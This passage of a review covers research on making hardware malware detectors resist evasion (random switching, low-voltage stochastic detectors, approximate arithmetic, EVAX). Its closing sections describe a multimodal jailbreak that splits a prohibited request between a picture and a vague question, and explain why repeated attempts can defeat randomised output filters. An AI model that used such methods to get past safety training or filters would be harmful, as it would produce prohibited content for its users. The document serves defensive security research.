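Dbouk and Shanbhag then worked out when switching helps, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). Switching between two classifiers beats using the better one alone only if the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change, is larger than the difference between their error rates under attack. Choosing each classifier half the time is then best, as in Vorobeychik and Li's model of targeted attacks. RHMD's benefit therefore depends heavily on the limit on the malware's slowdown. If that limit lets the attacker add enough instructions to fool both detectors at once, switching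 gains nothing.

They also showed that a pool of k classifiers with equal error rates under attack can at best divide that rate by k. If an attacker can always evade each of six base detectors separately, at least one decision in six will be wrong. In practice the gains were much smaller than this limit. They trained five classifiers specifically for random switching, and the pool was right 47.4% of the time under attack, compared with 42.0% for a single classifier. The pool needed no more computation per decision, since only one classifier runs at a time.

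Other researchers have questioned whether the defence has to be random. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning a randomised classifier into a fixed one with similar performance, by making several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues removed the randomness from three published image defences. Two remained about as robust. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised it to 83%, and using three restored it fully.

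The theory of randomised classifiers is still developing. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, described the findings as conflicting. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, argued that randomisation can be crucial when there are many classes, but a malware detector has only two classes.

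Lucas and colleagues also found that randomness can help an attacker who can keep trying. A randomised classifier that is right about an input 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row, whereas a fixed classifier that is right about that input once will be right every time. They advise against randomness when the attacker knows how the defence works, but accept that it can help against attackers who can only send queries, the kind in RHMD's threat model.

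On a processor, repetition can favour the detector instead, because malware has to keep evading detection for as long as it runs. Suppose that malware always fools two of three base detectors and never the third, and that RHMD flags a program when more than half of 32 consecutive decisions go against it. The chance of a flag in any one set of 32 decisions is about 1.6%. But with one decision every 10,000 instructions, there are 46 such sets in 15 million instructions, the length of the research group's recordings, and the chance of at least one flag is about 53%. A fixed majority vote would never flag this malware. RHMD would also produce more false alarms, because it would be just as likely to flag a normal program that one base detector always got wrong.

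## Later defences and the move to language models

RHMD drew its base detectors with equal probability, which isn't always best when some are more accurate than others. Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) returned to the design in a journal article, *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion*. Abu-Ghazaleh, Ponomarev and Lei Yu, who had all worked on the 2017 paper, were co-authors. Khasawneh had moved to the faculty of George Mason University in autumn 2019, according to *Practical Hardware Assisted Always On Malware Detection*, a project poster by Abu-Ghazaleh and Ponomarev.

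### Choosing the odds

The article's main addition appears to be a method for choosing how often to draw each base detector. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues describe a version of RHMD that treats switching between detectors as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to the odds of drawing each detector, and the attacker then designs malware to suit them. The game is Bayesian because the defender knows only the probability of facing evasive or ordinary malware. The solution is the set of odds that catches the most malware across both kinds.

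An invented example shows how the best odds can differ from an even draw. Detector A catches 95% of ordinary malware and detector B catches 85%. Malware designed to evade one of them always gets past that one. But B catches 80% of the malware designed against A, and A catches 60% of the malware designed against B. If the defender draws A with probability p, the attacker can choose between two detection rates:

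- 0.8(1 − p) for malware designed against A
- 0.6p for malware designed against B

The attacker picks the lower detection rate, so the defender catches the most evasive malware by making the two rates equal. That happens at p = 4/7, where RHMD catches about 34% of evasive malware in any one decision. It also catches 90.7% of ordinary malware, 4.3 points less than A would alone. Switching is better than using A alone only if more than one malicious program in nine is evasive. Below that share, the defender should use A all the time, even though evasive malware then gets through.

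The difficulty in practice is estimating that share, because evasive malware is exactly what a detector tends to miss.

Other researchers also tried random switching. In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu applied it to detectors that use performance counters and improved accuracy on altered recordings by up to 31.5%.

### Unreliable arithmetic as a defence

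RHMD has to store several detectors. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, which Abu-Ghazaleh did not co-write, Islam and colleagues got varying answers from a single neural network by lowering the processor's supply voltage. Signals travel more slowly through a circuit at low voltage, so if the clock keeps its normal speed, some arrive too late and the result contains wrong bits.

They measured this on an Intel processor. Lowering the voltage by 103 to 145 millivolts, depending on the numbers being multiplied, was enough to cause errors. The errors appeared in different bits even when the processor repeated the same multiplication, but they never affected the sign or the eight lowest bits. Addition and subtraction produced no errors, probably because their circuits are shorter.

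The security tests were simulations. The team wrote a tool that inserted errors with the measured pattern into a neural network's calculations, and settled on an error rate of 10%, which cost about 2% in accuracy. They then attacked the detector as the 2017 study had, by training a copy and designing malware to evade the copy. With the attacker using separate training data, the results were:

| Classifier used for the copy | Agreement with normal detector | Agreement with stochastic detector | Evasion of normal detector | Evasion of stochastic detector |
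|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 68% | 31.3% | 5.8% |

The team reports that the detector catches more than 94% of evasive malware, but 9.7% got through in a test where the attacker had the defender's training data and copied the detector with logistic regression.

The drop in evasion is surprisingly large for errors that barely affect ordinary accuracy. Evasive malware may sit close to the decision threshold, where small errors matter most. But random errors should push a borderline program back over the threshold about half the time, not 95%, so the attacker's poorer copies of the detector presumably account for much of the effect.

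An attacker could make better copies by running each program several times and taking the majority answer. If the errors change the detector's answer on a given program 20% of the time, the majority answer from nine runs will match the error-free answer about 98% of the time. The study doesn't test this attack, which is similar to the persistent querying that Lucas and colleagues warned about.

Islam and colleagues also compared their detector with RHMD. Their detector caught more than half of the evasive malware that the most resilient RHMD missed, though its accuracy on ordinary programs was less than 2% lower. It took 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 7.7 for an RHMD with two base detectors, and needed to store only one 71-kilobyte model.

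The detector used about 15% less power than the same network at normal voltage. The team also reports a saving of over 75% compared with RHMD, but at a voltage 40% below normal. Errors had already appeared at reductions of roughly 9% to 12%, so a detector at that voltage would probably make too many to be useful. The stronger argument for low voltage is that it supplies randomness with almost no extra time or energy. When a hardware random number generator added noise after every multiplication instead, the detector was about 62 times slower and used about 112 times as much energy.

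Each chip would need its own calibration, and the system would have to adjust the voltage as the temperature changes. It would also have to stop malware from resetting the voltage, and confine the low voltage to the detector to avoid causing errors in other programs.

### Defensive Approximation

The idea of defending a classifier with inexact arithmetic came from an earlier project on image recognition. Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) described it in *Defensive Approximation*, which they presented at the architecture conference ASPLOS in 2021. Abu-Ghazaleh is the last of the paper's seven authors, who also include Alouani and Khasawneh.

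They replaced the multiplier in an image classifier with a simpler, inaccurate one. A multiplier contains many small adders, each adding two bits, A and B, and a carry from the previous column. The simplified adder ignores the incoming carry, outputs B as the sum and passes on A as the new carry. Adding 1 and 1 with no carry therefore gives 3 instead of 2. In 96% of random tests, the product was larger in absolute value than the correct one.

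These errors depend on the numbers but don't change from one run to the next, so the classifier is fixed, unlike RHMD or Stochastic-HMDs. It is protected because it differs from the classifier the attacker expected.

In the main test, the attacker knew the ordinary classifier completely but didn't know that the victim used inexact hardware. The group created altered pictures with eight standard attacks and kept those that fooled the ordinary classifier. Depending on the attack, between 1% and 28% of the handwritten digits and between 12% and 38% of the CIFAR-10 pictures also fooled the inexact version. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 97.93% to 97.67% for digits and from 81% to 80% for CIFAR-10.

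An attacker who copied the inexact digit classifier by querying it did no better, succeeding at most 27% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the hardware could always succeed eventually, but had to distort the pictures three to six times as much, measured by mean squared error. This result is based on few pictures, because simulating the hardware made each attack take five or six days.

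The attacks in the main test may also have been too weak. *DNNShield* (2022) compared several defences based on approximation and found that they worked fairly well when the classifier mislabelled an altered picture with low or medium confidence. When the attacker pushed the picture well past the decision boundary, a fixed error rate was not enough to reveal the attack. Stochastic-HMDs could have the same weakness, since malware authors can add more instructions than they need to evade their copy of the detector, though this slows the program.

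### EVAX: detecting attacks on the processor

Abu-Ghazaleh returned to hardware detectors with a narrower target in *EVAX* (2022), written with Ajorpaz, Moghimi, Jeffrey Collins, Gilles Pokam and Dean Tullsen. EVAX is designed to detect attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre, which tricks a processor into running instructions too early and then reads the traces they leave.

Defences against Spectre slow every program down. EVAX switches them on only when its detector reports an attack. This cut the overhead from 27% to 1.26% for one defence, InvisiSpec, and from 74% to 3.45% for another, fencing.

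The 2017 group retrained its detectors on evasive malware after each round of attack. EVAX instead uses a generative network to produce evasive attacks in advance and trains the detector on them, which the team calls "evasion vaccination". The same method helps design new performance counters suited to security.

The team reports four false positives per million instructions. At that rate, a processor running a billion instructions a second would raise 4,000 false alarms every second. If a detector made one decision every 10,000 instructions, as the group's 2015 design did, 4% of its decisions would be false alarms. This rate is workable for EVAX because a false alarm only slows the machine briefly, but it would be too high for a detector that deleted programs.

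The choice of target also helps, because the author of a side-channel attack, which depends on timing, has little room to pad it.

### Detectors since 2024

Outside Abu-Ghazaleh's group, He et al. tried to recognise evasion itself by putting another classifier in front of the malware detector to decide whether an input had been altered. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for altered malware and nothing for other programs. It identified all the altered samples in their test. After retraining on such samples, their best malware detector reached a detection rate of 96.1%. Their retraining results also show the weakness of linear detectors.

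Their attack is unusual, however, because it changes the counter values on their way to the detector, using malicious firmware for example, and leaves the malware itself alone. The altered values can therefore be ones that no working program could produce, which may make them easier to recognise. An attacker with that much control over the machine might also find it simpler to disable the detector.

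*Obfuscation-Resistant Hardware Malware Detection*, by He, Fernandes and Sayadi, addresses a more ordinary threat, malware whose writers have scrambled its code. Scrambling changes how a program runs as well as how its file looks, so it can change the counter readings. Their detector uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data.

In October 2026, Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues pointed out that RHMD and the other defences all assume that the detector's circuitry works. Their simulations suggest that using several detectors can also limit the effect of hardware faults. In a logistic regression detector with four counters, 24% of the single faults they tried cut the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points. When ten such detectors voted with equal weight, none of the faults they tried had that large an effect. RHMD doesn't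 use voting, but a fault in one of six base detectors would affect only about a sixth of its decisions.

Stochastic-HMDs deliberately lowers the voltage to create faults, but Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues list voltage manipulation among the ways an attacker could damage a detector.

### From detectors to language models

Abu-Ghazaleh presented the malware detectors as part of machine learning security before his group published on language models. His talk abstract for 2021–2023, on IEEE Computer Society's *Nael Abu-Ghazaleh* page, doesn't mention language models but gives three examples of recent work: attacks on hardware malware detectors, and detectors that resist them; stealing a neural network's secret parameters through a side channel; and using approximate computing to make machine learning more robust.

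In 2023 Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues at Riverside turned to language models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the model, where the malicious input enters, how the attack works and its goal. The goal may be to worsen the model's answers, bypass its safety training or make it produce something that harms its user, such as insecure code.

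The survey cites the RHMD paper as an example of research on inputs that evade malware detection. The survey also describes an attacker who has no inside knowledge of the target and attacks a copy trained on its outputs, which closely matches the 2017 method.

In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) studied models that accept both pictures and text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce material its safety training should prevent. The attacker has no access to the language model but has the component that converts pictures into a form the model can use. Developers often take that component from public sources, so the attacker doesn't need to copy anything.

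The attack splits a prohibited request between a harmless-looking picture and a vague written question. The group tested it on two open models with 6,400 queries covering eight kinds of prohibited content. Safety training that worked on text alone often failed when part of the request was in a picture. The work later appeared as a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

The attackers in these studies start from different positions:

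| Study | What the attacker has | What the attacker changes | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khasawneh and colleagues (2017) | The detector's decisions on chosen programs | Instructions added to malware | Malware passes as normal |
| Guesmi and colleagues, main test | The ordinary classifier, but not the inexact hardware | A picture | A wrong label |
| Shayegani and colleagues, *Jailbreak in pieces* | The picture component, but not the language model | A picture, paired with a vague question | A prohibited answer |

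The group has continued in this direction. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a later paper by Shayegani, Abu-Ghazaleh, Dong and others, *Misaligned roles, misplaced images*, on weaknesses in the safety training of models that handle images. Lei Yu, a co-author of *Misaligned roles, misplaced images*, has the same name as a co-author of RHMD, but the name is common and they may be different people.

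Some of the continuity between the two subjects is documented. Abu-Ghazaleh worked on both, and the survey cites RHMD. It also cites *DeepMem* (2023), a study by Abu-Ghazaleh, Alouani and several of the survey's authors on hiding data in machine learning models. Alouani had worked on Defensive Approximation and Stochastic-HMDs.

The idea that the detectors led to the language-model research is only an inference. RHMD is one of more than 170 works the survey cites, and the survey traces attacks of this kind to research from 2013 on fooling classifiers in general. Many security researchers took up language models after ChatGPT's release, and Abu-Ghazaleh might have done so even without having worked on malware.

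### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers can change a prompt more freely than evasive malware, which has to keep working and usually has to stay fast. They can reword the prompt completely, or move part of it into a picture, as long as the model's answer is still useful. They do have some reason to keep prompts inconspicuous, because people and automatic filters can spot strange text.

Malware detectors and language models also fail in different ways. A detector makes an error when it passes a malicious program, and the correct answer is usually clear. The survey by Shayegani and colleagues separates jailbreaks from attacks on classifiers because a jailbroken model produces something unsafe rather than a wrong label. Someone then has to judge whether the text is harmful and whether it really answers the request.

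The most important difference for RHMD is how often the attacker has to succeed. Malware has to evade the detector repeatedly, which randomness makes harder, but a jailbreak has to work only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which can help the attacker because a prompt that fails once may succeed when repeated.

A separate filter that checks a model's answers before the user sees them is closer to a malware detector, because it makes a yes-or-no decision. According to the survey, such filters are less effective than they might seem. Switching among several filters at random would make them harder to copy, but an attacker who could keep trying would still need only one harmful answer to get through.
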